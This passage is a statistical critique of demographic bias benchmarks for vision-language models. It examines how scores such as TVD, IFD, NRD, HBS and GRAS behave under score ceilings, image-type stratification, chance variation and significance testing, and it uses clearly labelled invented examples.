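The score reaches its maximum, 2(n − 1)/n² for n groups, when one group accounts for everybody. This maximum is 0.50 for two genders and 0.444 for three age groups or three skin tones. Across the seven models, DBS multiplied by 100 averaged 29.43 for gender and 26.85 for age, and Tang and colleagues concluded that gender had the highest average bias. However, the gender score is 59% of its maximum and the age score is 60%.

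The Help Bias Score (HBS) applies the same formula to help rates, after dividing each group's rate by the sum of all the groups' rates. It has the same ceiling. The prompts for this test specified the bystander's gender, age or skin tone. Combining all the models, Tang and colleagues reported help rates of 55.64% for women and 61.50% for men. For young, middle-aged and older bystanders, the rates were 55.64%, 61.56% and 64.92%. (Their text names middle-aged people as the most likely helpers, which contradicts these figures.)

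| Measure calculated from the help rates | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate minus lowest | 5.9 points | 9.3 points |
| Mean distance from the average of the groups' rates | 2.9 points | 3.4 points |
| HBS × 100 | 2.50 | 1.85 |
| HBS as a share of its ceiling | 5.0% | 4.2% |

The help rates differ more by age than by gender, but HBS ranks gender first because it divides by the sum of the rates, which grows with every extra group. Dividing by the average rate instead would put age slightly ahead. Dividing HBS by its maximum still leaves gender first, because the maximum falls only from 0.50 for two groups to 0.444 for three.

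Gender also leads when Tang and colleagues calculate HBS for each model and average the results, with 7.59 against 4.21 for age. Gender still leads when each score is multiplied by its number of groups, but the lead depends on one model, Seedream-5.0, which has a gender score of 22.54. Their comparison of detailed actions, such as posture and physical intervention, is better evidence for the importance of gender. They average this measure over pairs of groups, so it does not shrink in the same way. It was 5.18 for gender and 1.44 for age.

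### When to divide by the ceiling

In the table, s is a group's share of the answers and n is the number of identities. The ceilings for DBS, HBS and NRD are for separate categories, while IFD combines all three AesBiasBench categories.

| Score | Divisor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| TVD between two identities | 2 | 1 |
| TVD from an identity to the pool | 2 | 1 − s |
| Size-weighted mean TVD from the pool | 2, with weights s | 1 − Σs² |
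| Multigroup dissimilarity | the ceiling of the weighted mean | 1, with enough answers |
| IFD on PARA, three answers | 3 categories × 3 answers | 1.64 |
| IFD on PARA, eight answers | 3 categories × 8 answers | 0.75 |
| NRD, one answer and one image type | n, inside the square root | 0.50 for two identities, 0.40 for five |
| DBS and HBS | n | 0.50 for two identities, 0.444 for three |
| Mean gap between two groups over 52 occupations | 52 | 0.038 |

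Dividing by the ceiling doesn't change the ranking of models that took the same test, since they all have the same ceiling. It helps when tests differ in group sizes or answer lists, provided the scores can reach the ceiling used. For example, the simpler bound of 2.0 for IFD with three answers does not account for five age bands having to share those answers.

The adjustment also hides some differences. In the example with five equal groups, dividing the weighted mean of 0.128 by its ceiling of 0.80 gives an adjusted score of 0.16. With two groups, the same distance of 0.40 gives an adjusted score of 0.40. The five-group score is lower because four of the groups do not differ from one another, even though the fifth differs from them as much as the two groups differ from each other.

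Dividing IFD by its ceiling can hide strong bias in a single category. If a model never gave men and women the same answer but ignored age and education, its IFD would be only 14% of the ceiling with three answer options and 11% with eight. Analysts can avoid this by publishing a separate score for each category. Han and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of examples for each group and answer, how groups and answers were combined, and why those methods were chosen.

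## What changes when answers are split by image type?

IFD pools all of a model's answers for an identity, regardless of what the pictures show. For NRD, Li and colleagues sort PARA's photographs into nine image types: portrait, animal, plant, scene, building, still life, night scene, indoor and others. Splitting the answers by type can reveal differences that pooling hides. In tests that show a model different people, it can also make a gap disappear or reverse.

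### Conditional demographic parity

Conditional demographic parity requires demographic parity within each stratum, such as each image type. A model that satisfies it in AesBiasBench gives the same distribution of answers for men and women within each of the nine image types, including portraits and animals.

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, illustrate the condition with an invented bank.

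| Income | Male approval | Female approval | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The bank approves half of the men and half of the women, so it satisfies demographic parity. But at every income level, men's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher than women's. The overall rates match only because most of the women have high incomes and most of the men have low ones.

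Someone has to decide which strata to use. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes the strata as "legitimate" factors, meaning ones with an ethical or legal justification. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker can game the condition by choosing convenient factors. For example, a bank that rejected most applicants from a minority neighborhood could look fair by comparing applicants only within neighborhoods.

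### Opposite gaps that cancel

Suppose a model judges equal numbers of portraits and night scenes under both gender prompts. (This example and some of this section's other calculations use invented data for illustration.) The table gives the model's positive/normal/negative percentages.

| Image type | As a male | As a female | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 60/20/20 | 40/40/20 | 0.20 |
| Night scenes | 40/40/20 | 60/20/20 | 0.20 |
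| Both pooled | 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 | 0 |

IFD is zero because the pooled distributions match, even though the model's answers differ by gender on both image types. NRD is 0.126 because it compares the group shares within each type before combining them.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models when it tested whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias makes other kinds worse. The overall results showed no such effect, but when the researchers separated the questions by context, results were significantly worse in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

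### When every identity judges the same images

In AesBiasBench, image type cannot create a gap between identities, because each identity judges the same photographs. If w(m) is the fraction of images that belong to type m, each pooled share is a weighted average of the shares within types:

p(g,k) = Σₘ w(m) × p(g,k | m)

The weights are the same for men and women, so the pooled gap for an answer is the weighted average of the gaps within types. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. It follows that

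TVD(pooled) ≤ Σₘ w(m) × TVD(type m)

The two sides are equal only if, for each answer, no two types have gaps in opposite directions. A model that satisfies conditional parity also satisfies demographic parity, and a pooled TVD of 0.20 means at least one type has a TVD of 0.20 or more.

The invented model with answers of 50/30/20 and 30/30/40 might owe its pooled TVD of 0.20 to the following pattern.

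| Image type | As a male | As a female | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 portraits | 70/20/10 | 10/20/70 | 0.60 |
| 50 night scenes | 30/40/30 | 50/40/10 | 0.20 |
| All 100 images | 50/30/20 | 30/30/40 | 0.20 |

The average within types is 0.40, twice the pooled figure. On night scenes the female prompt produces more positive answers, which offsets part of the large gap on portraits in the pooled figure. The pooled tally implies that at least 20 images received different answers under the two prompts, while the split implies at least 40, made up of 30 portraits and 10 night scenes.

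Splitting images into finer types can only raise this average or leave it unchanged. In the extreme case, every photograph is its own type, each TVD is 0 or 1, and the average is the fraction of photographs whose answer changed. Part of the increase can come from chance, since answer frequencies vary more in small groups.

The inequality can fail when a model refuses to judge some images. Suppose a model is given 50 portraits and 50 night scenes. For both genders, it rates 80% of the portraits and 40% of the night scenes it judges as positive, but it refuses 40 of the portraits when prompted "as a female". Its pooled positive rate is then 60% for men and 46.7% for women, even though the two genders have equal rates within each image type. Analysts can avoid this by comparing only the images that the model judged under both prompts.

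### When the people in the pictures differ

If the test varies the person in the photograph, the photographs of men and women can also have different mixes of backgrounds. Suppose a model classifies each person in 100 photographs of men and 100 of women as a manager or not a manager.

| Background | "Yes" for men | "Yes" for women |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Kitchen | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
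| All photographs | 52 of 100 (52%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

The model answers "yes" more often for women in both settings, but more often for men overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because the model associates offices with managers and most of the men are in offices. If the model ignored gender and answered "yes" for 60% of people in offices and 20% in kitchens, men would still be 24 points ahead overall (52% against 28%).

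An analyst can remove the effect of the mix by using the same mix for both genders. With half the photographs from each setting, the rates are 40% for men and 50% for women. These rates are better evidence of how the model reacts to gender itself. The original 14-point gap still matters if a company runs the model on photographs with the original mix, because the model will call women managers less often than men.

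Demographic parity and conditional parity do not imply each other here, unlike in AesBiasBench. The bank satisfies only demographic parity, while a model whose answers depend on kitchens but not on gender satisfies only conditional parity. Some comparisons are also impossible. If every photograph taken in a garage shows a man, the test cannot show how the model would answer for a woman there.

### Evidence on backgrounds

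Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured how closely backgrounds are associated with gender in four widely used photograph collections. They trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from one aspect of the picture at a time, using equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy was 50%. Classifiers given only a list of objects were correct 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection. Those given the picture with the person blacked out were correct 58% to 66% of the time. Accuracy from lighting alone was close to chance in three collections but reached 60% in the fourth, PHASE.

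They then asked six vision-language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". Their bias score is the difference in the share of "Yes" answers between men and women. They recalculated it after blurring backgrounds, blacking out objects, shifting colors or changing brightness, and checked that these edits did not affect how human viewers perceived gender.

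On the COCO-gender collection, a weak blur changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by 166% but LLaVA-1.5-7B's by only 6%. A change above 100% means the gap either more than doubled or reversed. Changes in brightness moved the scores by less than 10%. Masking objects also changed the rankings on the FACET collection, where Qwen2-VL-7B went from the least biased model to the second most biased.

A feature that differs between images of men and women distorts the comparison only if the model responds to it. The strength of a feature's link with gender only partly predicted how much the score changed when that feature was edited (correlation 0.31). In the MIAP collection, backgrounds predicted gender 58% of the time, and blurring them changed one model's score by up to 203%. In PHASE, lighting predicted gender slightly better, but altering it changed no model's score by more than 6%.

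The percentages can exaggerate the effect because they are relative to the original gap. Hirota and colleagues excluded gaps below half a percentage point, but a gap that grew from 0.6 to 1.6 points would still be a 167% change. Some results are also erratic. For Qwen2-VL-7B on FACET, the score changed by 41% when 10% of objects were masked, 2% when 20% were masked, and 69% when 30% were masked.

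They conclude that current benchmarks reflect models' responses to these features "rather than actual gender bias". The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the scores are sensitive to background. It does not measure how much of the original gap came from background, and blurring could affect answers about men and women differently. Chen and colleagues found gaps after editing only the faces, so backgrounds are not the whole explanation.

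Sorting photographs by background accounts only for the differences that the labels record, and two photographs labeled "kitchen" can still differ in many ways. Hirota and colleagues consider it infeasible to label and balance every such feature, and they warn that removing everything related to gender can discard useful information. Khazaie and colleagues use the simpler method of cropping the photographs to the face, which removes most of the background but not differences in lighting or expression.

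Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with its average change under such edits. They would regard a model with a gap of 0.05 and an average change of 10% as "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and an average change of 50%. But even if the smaller gap rose by 50% and the larger one fell by 10%, both would be 0.045, so changes of average size would not make the second model look worse than the first. Publishing both numbers is useful, but instability alone is not a reason to prefer the model with the larger gap.

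### How NRD combines image types

NRD sums the squared deviations for all image types without averaging them. Splitting every type into two halves with identical answers therefore multiplies the score by √2, although the model has not changed.

| Number of types, all with the invented model's answers | NRD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.137 |
| 9 | 0.292 |

Dividing the sum by the number of types would correct this. PARA has nine types, so its NRD would be divided by √9, or 3. NRD gives every type a weight of 1, so its weights add up to the number of types. The general measure of conditional disparity that Ghassemi and colleagues propose avoids the problem by requiring the weights for the strata to add up to 1.

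The number of types is partly arbitrary. Yang and colleagues used a scene-classification model to label PARA's photographs and then corrected the labels by hand. Each photograph has one label, but the labels mix subjects, places and times of day. A portrait taken indoors at night could fit three of them.

NRD also gives rare types as much weight as common ones. If a test has 900 landscapes with a TVD of 0.02 between the answers for men and women, and 100 portraits with a TVD of 0.40, the average TVD is 0.21 when the two types count equally and 0.058 when they are weighted by number of images.

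| Way of combining the types | Result |
|---|---|
| Average weighted by number of images | 0.058 |
| Plain average | 0.210 |
| Square root of the average squared TVD | 0.283 |
| Largest TVD | 0.400 |

Weighting by the number of images suits a developer whose users will upload a mix of pictures similar to the dataset's. A plain average is better for checking whether a model's bias extends across many kinds of image, and the largest TVD is suitable when no type may exceed a limit. On PARA, the weighted and plain averages should differ little, because most types have close to 10% of the images.

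Ghassemi and colleagues point out that when the groups being compared contain different people, weighting each stratum by its amount of data can neglect the smaller group. Suppose a bank has ten times as many female applicants as male, and most of the women have high incomes while most of the men have low incomes. A disparity among low-income applicants then barely affects the average. They suggest weighting each stratum by the average of its shares in the two groups instead. Both methods give the same result in AesBiasBench, because both genders have the same mix of images.

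Undefined shares, which arise when no identity received a given answer on some image type, can also distort NRD. Skipping them or replacing them with equal shares would add nothing to the score, but software that guards against division by zero might set them to zero. With two identities, each share would then be 0.5 below the equal share, and the squared deviations would add up to 0.50. This is the maximum, the same score as when one gender receives every instance of an answer. With five identities, the squared deviations would add up to only 0.20, against a maximum of 0.80. An unused answer could therefore look like extreme gender bias, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they handled this case.

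### The results on artworks

Li and colleagues also tested seven models on LAPIS, a collection of 11,723 artworks, using only the assessment task. Five belong to the InternVL2.5 family. The other two are Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Q-Insight, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further to judge images.

| Model | IFD | NRD, age | NRD, gender | NRD, geography | NRD, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.465 | 0.530 | 0.648 | 0.465 | 0.509 |
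| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.444 | 0.154 | 0.303 | 0.169 | 0.226 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.356 | 0.076 | 0.318 | 0.152 | 0.135 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 0.286 | 0.126 | 0.225 | 0.141 | 0.204 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 0.202 | 0.336 | 0.468 | 0.299 | 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.152 | 0.566 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.325 |
| Q-Insight | 0.616 | 0.503 | 0.537 | 0.383 | 0.421 |

Within the InternVL2.5 family, IFD falls at every step from 2B to 38B, but NRD does not. The 38B model has the lowest IFD of the five but the second-highest NRD in every category, always more than twice that of the 26B model. On education, its NRD is even higher than that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose IFD is almost six times as high. On artworks, Li and colleagues' conclusion that both scores fall with size is therefore true only of IFD.

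They do not specify which image types they used for LAPIS. PARA's nine types do not fit, since LAPIS has no labels for animals, night scenes or indoor pictures. *LAPIS* (Maerten, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists seven genres of artwork: abstract, cityscape, flower painting, landscape, nude painting, portrait and still life. The collection also has 26 styles. Among those with listed counts, the number of works ranges from 79 (Analytical Cubism) to 1,839 (Abstract Expressionism).

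Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.773 for gender, but NRD cannot exceed 0.50 with a single image type. If Li and colleagues used their printed formula, they must have divided the artworks into at least three types. The 38B model's gender score of 0.468 implies a typical deviation from equal shares of 0.177 if they used seven genres, but only 0.092 if they used 26 styles.

The number of types cannot explain why the 38B model ranks so high, as long as all the models had the same types. Several other explanations are possible:

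- **Cancellation.** The 38B model may favor one identity on some types and another identity on others. These gaps would raise NRD but partly cancel in IFD.
- **Rare answers.** NRD gives each of the three answers equal weight. If the 38B model seldom answers "negative" but does so mostly for one identity, NRD could be high while IFD stays low.
- **Small counts.** A few answers in a small genre or style can produce very unequal shares by chance.
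- **Unused answers.** If the 38B model never gives some answer on several types, its score depends on how the researchers handled the undefined shares.

The published data are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. That would require counts of how often each model gave each answer, by identity and image type. With those counts, an analyst could recalculate NRD with all the artworks grouped as one image type. If the 38B model then had the lowest NRD in its family, the split by type would explain its high rank. If it stayed near the top, the analyst could test whether rare answers were the cause by weighting each answer by how often the model used it.

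## How much of a score can come from chance?

A model that ignores identity can still get a disparity score above zero. If its answers vary from one run to the next, the tallies for two identities will almost never match exactly, and TVD counts every mismatch as a difference. The effect is small when each tally contains thousands of answers, but it can produce most of a score that depends on rare answers or small groups. (The chance levels in this section are illustrative calculations, except where the text credits a source.)

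### Why random errors raise a distance

Suppose a model's true shares of positive, normal and negative answers are 40%, 30% and 30% under both gender prompts, and it picks each answer independently at random. Over 100 images, it might answer "positive" 44 times for men and 37 times for women, then 38 and 43 times in a repeat test. The differences, +7 and −5, average to +1, but TVD ignores the signs, so they average to 6. Even though the true distance is zero, the TVD between the genders would average about 0.08 over many repeats.

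This chance level is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. It is 0.025 for 1,000 answers per identity and 0.0045 for the 31,220 images in PARA. With the same 40/30/30 shares, a model whose answers did not depend on identity would get an IFD of about 0.007 on PARA. Chance therefore has little effect on scores that pool all the answers from a large dataset.

The error also shrinks as the true gap grows, because random variation rarely reverses a large gap. If the true shares are 50/30/20 for men and 30/30/40 for women, the TVD from 100 images averages about 0.226 instead of the true 0.200. Nearly all of the excess comes from "normal", the one answer with no true gap.

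Lum and colleagues prove that the error runs upward for several common measures of disparity, using a result called Jensen's inequality. For absolute values, it states that the average size of a quantity is at least as large as the size of its average. Let Y(k) be the observed rate for group k, such as its share of positive answers, and μ(k) the true rate. Let Ȳ and μ̄ be the averages of these rates over all groups, and let E stand for the average over many repeats of the test. Then

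E|Y(k) − Ȳ| ≥ |E(Y(k) − Ȳ)| = |μ(k) − μ̄|

The two sides are equal only if the observed difference never changes sign. IFD sums gaps of this kind, so it has the same upward error.

In a simulation, Lum and colleagues split about 5,000 people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. All six summary measures, including the gap between the highest and lowest groups, were too high on average. The error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. Language could therefore look like a bigger problem than age when 40 languages are compared with 15 age groups, even if the true disparities were the same.

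### Correcting a variance

The variance between groups, which averages squared differences instead of absolute ones, is easier to correct. Lum and colleagues show that

E[variance of observed rates] = variance of true rates + average of σ(k)²

where σ(k) is the standard error of group k's rate, the typical size of its random error. Their correction subtracts an estimate of the last term and replaces any negative result with zero. It goes back to work by the statistician William Cochran in 1954.

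The invented model's positive rates of 50% and 30% have a variance of 0.020. With 100 independent answers per gender, the average squared standard error is 0.0023, and subtracting it leaves a corrected variance of 0.0177. With only 10 answers per gender, the average squared standard error is 0.023, which is more than the observed variance, so the corrected variance is set to zero.

The subtraction works because random errors add the same amount to the variance regardless of the true differences between groups. But chance adds far less to absolute gaps when the true distance is large, so subtracting the chance level of 0.08 from a TVD of 0.20 would usually take away too much.

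Lum and colleagues also warn against the standard bootstrap as a way of showing uncertainty. In a bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly resamples the observed data, recalculates the score each time, and reports the interval that holds the middle 95% of results. The observed data already contain random error, and resampling adds a second round. In simulations with 100 groups whose true rates were identical, these intervals never contained the true value of zero, even when the researchers applied the correction above to each sample. A "double-corrected" version, which subtracts both rounds of error, contained the true value in 93.0% to 99.7% of simulations.

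The correction changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, then compared five racial groups and eight age groups. White people made up 86% of the test set, and the oldest age group made up 0.1%. For the true positive rate, the share of high earners the model correctly identified, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it. After the correction, the data could no longer rule out equal rates, though the model may still have treated the groups differently.

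### Rare details in generated stories

Chance has a much larger effect on Hirota and colleagues' story scores, because they score every job, personality trait or other detail separately. If the user's gender makes no difference, each story about a plumber is equally likely to have come from a man's photograph or a woman's. A job that appears in two stories scores 100 half the time, when both stories come from photographs of the same gender, and 0 the other half. The table shows the average score chance would produce on their 0–100 scale.

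| Stories containing the detail | Two genders | Seven racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 86 |
| 10 | 25 | 37 |
| 100 | 8 | 11 |

For two genders and k stories, the chance level is roughly 100 × √(2/(πk)) if the detail appears in a small fraction of all stories.

Hirota and colleagues don't mention a minimum number of appearances for each job. If an unbiased model used 56 jobs about equally often, each would appear in about 18 of its 1,000 stories, and chance alone would give the model a job score of about 18. GPT-5 scored 18.87, but without knowing how often each job appeared, a reader can't tell how much of that score is bias.

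The type of detail also affects the score. Across the 20 models, job scores averaged 46.1 for gender and 31.6 for race, while scores for family situation averaged 23.1 and 10.9. The model that extracted the details could return any job title but had only three options for family situation: single, married or single parent. Free text spreads the stories over many rare job titles, so jobs would score higher than family situation even if the models had no bias. Stereotypes may also be stronger for jobs.

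Chance does not explain why mechanics kept appearing for male users and nurses for female users, because it would not consistently favor the same direction. A list of the most skewed jobs is weaker evidence, since ranking by skew tends to pick out rare jobs, which can look skewed by chance. Setting a minimum count, or weighting each detail by how often it appears, would make the averages more reliable.

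According to the captions of the detailed results, Hirota and colleagues calculated a term-explanation score for each term and then averaged the scores. With 100 pairs of explanations per term, an unbiased model would score about 8 for gender by chance, yet 17 of the 20 models scored below 7. The researchers probably combined the 20 terms in each field before calculating the score instead, which would give about 2,000 pairs and a chance level of about 1.8.

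Under that assumption, an unbiased model's average over the six fields would stay below about 2.7 in 95% of tests. LLaVA-1.6-7B (2.26), InternVL3.5-38B (2.35) and InternVL3-8B (2.52) are within this range, so their scores are not evidence of gender bias in explanations. InternVL3-14B's score of 14.41 is far above it.

### The chance level of NRD

NRD is also sensitive to rare answers, because it compares the identities' shares of each answer within each image type. Suppose there are n identities and M image types, and each identity is expected to receive a given answer c times per type. That makes about nc answers to divide within a type. If identity makes no difference, each of them is equally likely to belong to any identity, and the variance of one identity's share is

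(1/n) × (1 − 1/n) / (nc) = (n − 1) / (n³c)

Putting this variance into NRD's formula gives an approximate chance level for one answer of

√[ M(n − 1) / (n³c) ]

With nine image types and c equal to 5, the chance level is 0.47 for gender and 0.24 for a category with five identities. PARA has about 3,470 images per type, so c is 5 for an answer the model gives about 0.14% of the time. For an answer it gives 1% of the time, c is about 35 and the chance levels fall to 0.18 and 0.09.

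At any given c, the chance level for gender is about twice the level for age or education. Random variation in rare answers could therefore explain why Li and colleagues found gender to be the strongest influence. It could also raise NRD on the empathy task, where some of the eight emotions, such as disgust, may be rare. Li and colleagues report no chance levels, and calculating them requires the answer counts.

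In the artwork results, InternVL2.5-38B had the lowest IFD in its family but a gender NRD of 0.468. Chance alone would give a gender NRD of about 0.47 if Li and colleagues used the 26 styles in LAPIS as image types and the model answered "negative" for only about 70 of the 11,723 artworks under each prompt. This assumes that the "negative" answers were spread evenly over the styles and that the remaining artworks were divided equally between the other two answers. But the same counts would give only about 0.22 for five education levels, and the published education score is 0.484. Random variation in a rare answer is therefore unlikely to explain the scores fully.

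These chance levels all assume that answers are independent, but in AesBiasBench a model judges the same photographs under every identity. A deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same input, would score exactly zero if it ignored identity. Other models may vary their answers only on borderline images. If a model chose at random between "positive" and "normal" on 20 of 100 images and never changed its answer on the other 80, its TVD between genders would average 0.025 instead of 0.08.

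### The same problem in segregation research

Small neighborhoods or firms raise the dissimilarity index, segregation research's version of TVD, by chance, just as rare answers raise a bias score. *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation* (Allen, Burgess and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of equal numbers of men and women assigned at random to firms. If the firms are very large, the index is close to zero. If each firm has two people, half the firms will have one man and one woman, and the rest will be all male or all female. The index is then 0.5, the same as the chance level for a job that appears in two stories.

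*segregsmall* (D'Haultfœuille, Girard and Rathelot, 2021) distinguishes two benchmarks: evenness, where every firm has the same share of women, and randomness, where every firm has the same probability of employing a woman but the actual shares vary. A TVD of zero between two tallies corresponds to evenness. Evenness is the relevant benchmark for reviewing decisions a model has already made, because an accidental disparity still affects the people involved. Randomness is the better benchmark for predicting how the model will treat future users.

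Carrington and Troske (1997), in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*, modified the usual indices to measure departures from random allocation. If D is the observed index and D* is its average under random allocation, the adjusted index is

(D − D*) / (1 − D*)

when D is at least D*. It is zero when the observed index equals the chance level and 1 when segregation is complete. For the invented model, with a TVD of 0.20 and a chance level of 0.08, it gives 0.13.

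Allen and colleagues object that segregation isn't the sum of a systematic part and a random part. They simulated 50 units with about 30 people each, a 20% minority and a true index of 0.225. The observed index averaged 0.279. Carrington and Troske's adjustment lowered the average to about 0.125, which is farther from the true value.

They propose two other corrections. One simulates new data as if the observed shares were the true ones, measures how much the index rises, and subtracts that rise from the observed index. The other estimates the most likely true size of each gap given its standard error, and sets any gap smaller than one standard error to zero. In the same simulation, the corrected index averaged 0.230 with the first method and 0.219 with the second, both close to the true value.

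The corrections work less well when the data are very sparse. With about 10 people per unit, a 5% minority and a true index of 0.056, the observed index averaged 0.606, and the better correction lowered it only to 0.406. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend first testing whether chance alone could have produced the observed index. If it could, they advise against drawing further conclusions about segregation.

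### Shuffling the identity labels

The same kind of test works for a model, and it doesn't require a formula for the chance level. When every identity judges the same images, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. For each image, keep the answers the model gave but reassign the identity labels among them at random.
2. Recalculate the score from the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
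4. Report the original score beside the range that holds the middle 95% of the shuffled scores, and state what fraction of them were at least as high as the original.

If identity has no effect, every arrangement of the identity labels within an image is equally likely, so the scores recomputed after shuffling those labels show what chance would produce. Shuffling within images preserves the differences between images. It also accounts for answers that are not independent, since shuffling has no effect on an image that received the same answer under every identity. If a deterministic model ignores identity, all its shuffled scores are zero.

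The analyst needs the answers for each image, not just the totals. The invented model's totals could arise if as few as 20 images or as many as all 100 received different answers, and the shuffled scores differ greatly between these two cases.

| Pattern behind the same TVD of 0.20 | Average shuffled TVD | Shuffled scores of 0.20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 images change, all from positive (male) to negative (female) | 0.035 | about 2 in a million |
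| All 100 images change, in several directions | 0.097 | about 5 in 100 |

Chance explains the first pattern very poorly but could explain the second, even though both have the same IFD and TVD.

The procedure also works for NRD, as long as the analyst shuffles within each image and handles unused answers the same way every time. When a test shows different people instead of naming identities in the prompt, the analyst can shuffle the group labels across photographs. Hirota and colleagues matched their photographs of men and women for race and age, so it would make sense to shuffle gender only among people of the same race and age group.

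A biased model can still score inside the shuffled range, because a small test can miss a real difference. In a large benchmark, some scores will also suggest bias by chance. Testing 19 models on three tasks and three categories, as in AesBiasBench, would require 171 comparisons for NRD. Even if no model were biased, about nine of those comparisons would give scores in the top 5% of their shuffled ranges.

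### A control prompt with an irrelevant detail

Shuffling cannot separate the effect of gender from the effect of other wording changes. A model may change its answers when any clause in the prompt changes, even one unrelated to demographics.

In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five vision-language models whether people in photographs had certain personality traits. They phrased each question in five ways, such as "Is the person in the image [trait]?" and "Does the person look [trait]?" The phrasing had a statistically significant effect on the models' probability of answering "Yes". For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave different answers about one photograph depending on the phrasing.

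An irrelevant personal detail would make a suitable control. The tester could replace "As a male" and "As a female" with "As a person born on a Tuesday" and "As a person born on a Thursday". Five weekdays could replace the five age bands or education levels. The control would then have the same number of identities, and the same maximum IFD and NRD, as the category it is compared with.

If the TVD is 0.20 between the gender prompts and 0.03 between the weekday prompts, the model is responding to something more specific than a change of words. If the weekday prompts also produce 0.20, the gender score is poor evidence of a stereotype. This is plausible in AesBiasBench because a model that follows the instruction to use context implicitly may try to use the weekday.

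A tester needs several pairs of control prompts, because the detail changed in any one pair might have associations of its own. Several pairs would give a range of scores for irrelevant changes, and the tester could check whether the gender score is above that range. Subtracting the average control score from the gender score would be a mistake, because the effects of wording and gender can reinforce each other or cancel out.

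### Counting significant differences

GRAS, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, bases its score on statistical significance. It covers 100 traits, half positive and half negative, and four categories: gender, race, age and skin tone. For each trait and each of five wordings, it tests whether the average probability of "Yes" differs between groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups were the same. A trait counts as biased if the p-value is 0.05 or less for at least one wording. The GRAS Bias Score is the number of biased traits, averaged over the four categories.

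An unbiased model would score above zero by chance, although Malik and colleagues call zero the unbiased ideal. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a trait counts toward the score if any of its five wordings gives a significant result. If the five results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The wordings use the same faces, so the results are probably related, and the expected score for an unbiased model is between 5 and 23. Malik and colleagues do not mention correcting for this.

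The five models scored between 98 and 100, far more than false alarms could produce. This is strong evidence that the models' answers differ between these sets of photographs, but not that the differences are large. The gender test uses 3,570 photographs, and if half show each gender, a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations is enough to be significant. If the probability of "Yes" typically varies by 10 percentage points from face to face, that is a gap of only 0.7 points. With 100 photographs per gender, the gap would have to be about 2.8 points.

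Adding photographs raises the GRAS score of any model with small but real differences in its answers, until nearly every trait counts toward the score. The benchmark may already have reached that point, since scores range only from 98 for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 100 for Phi-4-multimodal. Phi-4-multimodal's answers could still have smaller average gaps than LLaVA-1.5-7B's. A score of 100 means that the test detected a difference for every trait in every category. It does not mean that the differences are as large as possible, although Malik and colleagues call it the "theoretical maximum bias".

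The results on positive and negative traits are more informative because they show a direction. For Phi-4-multimodal, men had an above-average probability of "Yes" on 98% of the negative traits and women on none. On positive traits, the figures were 34% for men and 44% for women. The printed rule counts a trait if the group is above average for at least one wording. Under that rule, the two percentages would have to add up to at least 100, because men and women can't both be below their combined average for any one wording. They add up to 98 for negative traits and 78 for positive traits, so the printed rule cannot have produced these results. Requiring a group to be above average for all five wordings would fit the published gender figures, and it would make the pattern harder to explain by chance.

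Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use significance to measure bias without giving larger tests higher scores. They calculate how many people a test would need to reliably detect the difference between a model's error rates for two groups. A smaller number means greater bias. In data from a face-recognition study, one algorithm correctly recognized 65.00% of Asian women and 79.78% of Asian men, a difference that would take a sample of 154 to detect. Another recognized 93.44% of Black women and 93.78% of Black men, which would take a sample of 88,612.

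The formula gives a required sample of about 100 answers per gender for the invented model's positive rates of 50% and 30%. Rates of 50% and 48% would require about 10,700. Testing more images makes these estimates more precise but, unlike in GRAS, does not systematically raise the bias score. However, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat the observed rates as exact. In a small test, random errors can make two equal rates look different, which makes the required sample look too small, so this score also needs a chance range beside it.

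## What can a low or a high score hide?

Even when an analyst has enough answers to rule out chance, a disparity score is easy to misread. TVD and the scores built on it measure only how far apart the groups' answers are. They don't show whether the answers are justified, which images changed, which way the answers moved or how often the model refused. (Examples with invented data, and counts worked out from published percentages, are again calculations made for illustration.)

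### Equal but unjustified answers

Khazaie and colleagues designed FairLens to detect unjustified answers as well as unequal ones. Its 1,505 photographs come from UTKFace, a collection of faces labeled by age, gender and race. Each model answered 38 multiple-choice questions and 31 free-text questions about each photograph, for a total of 103,845 answers.

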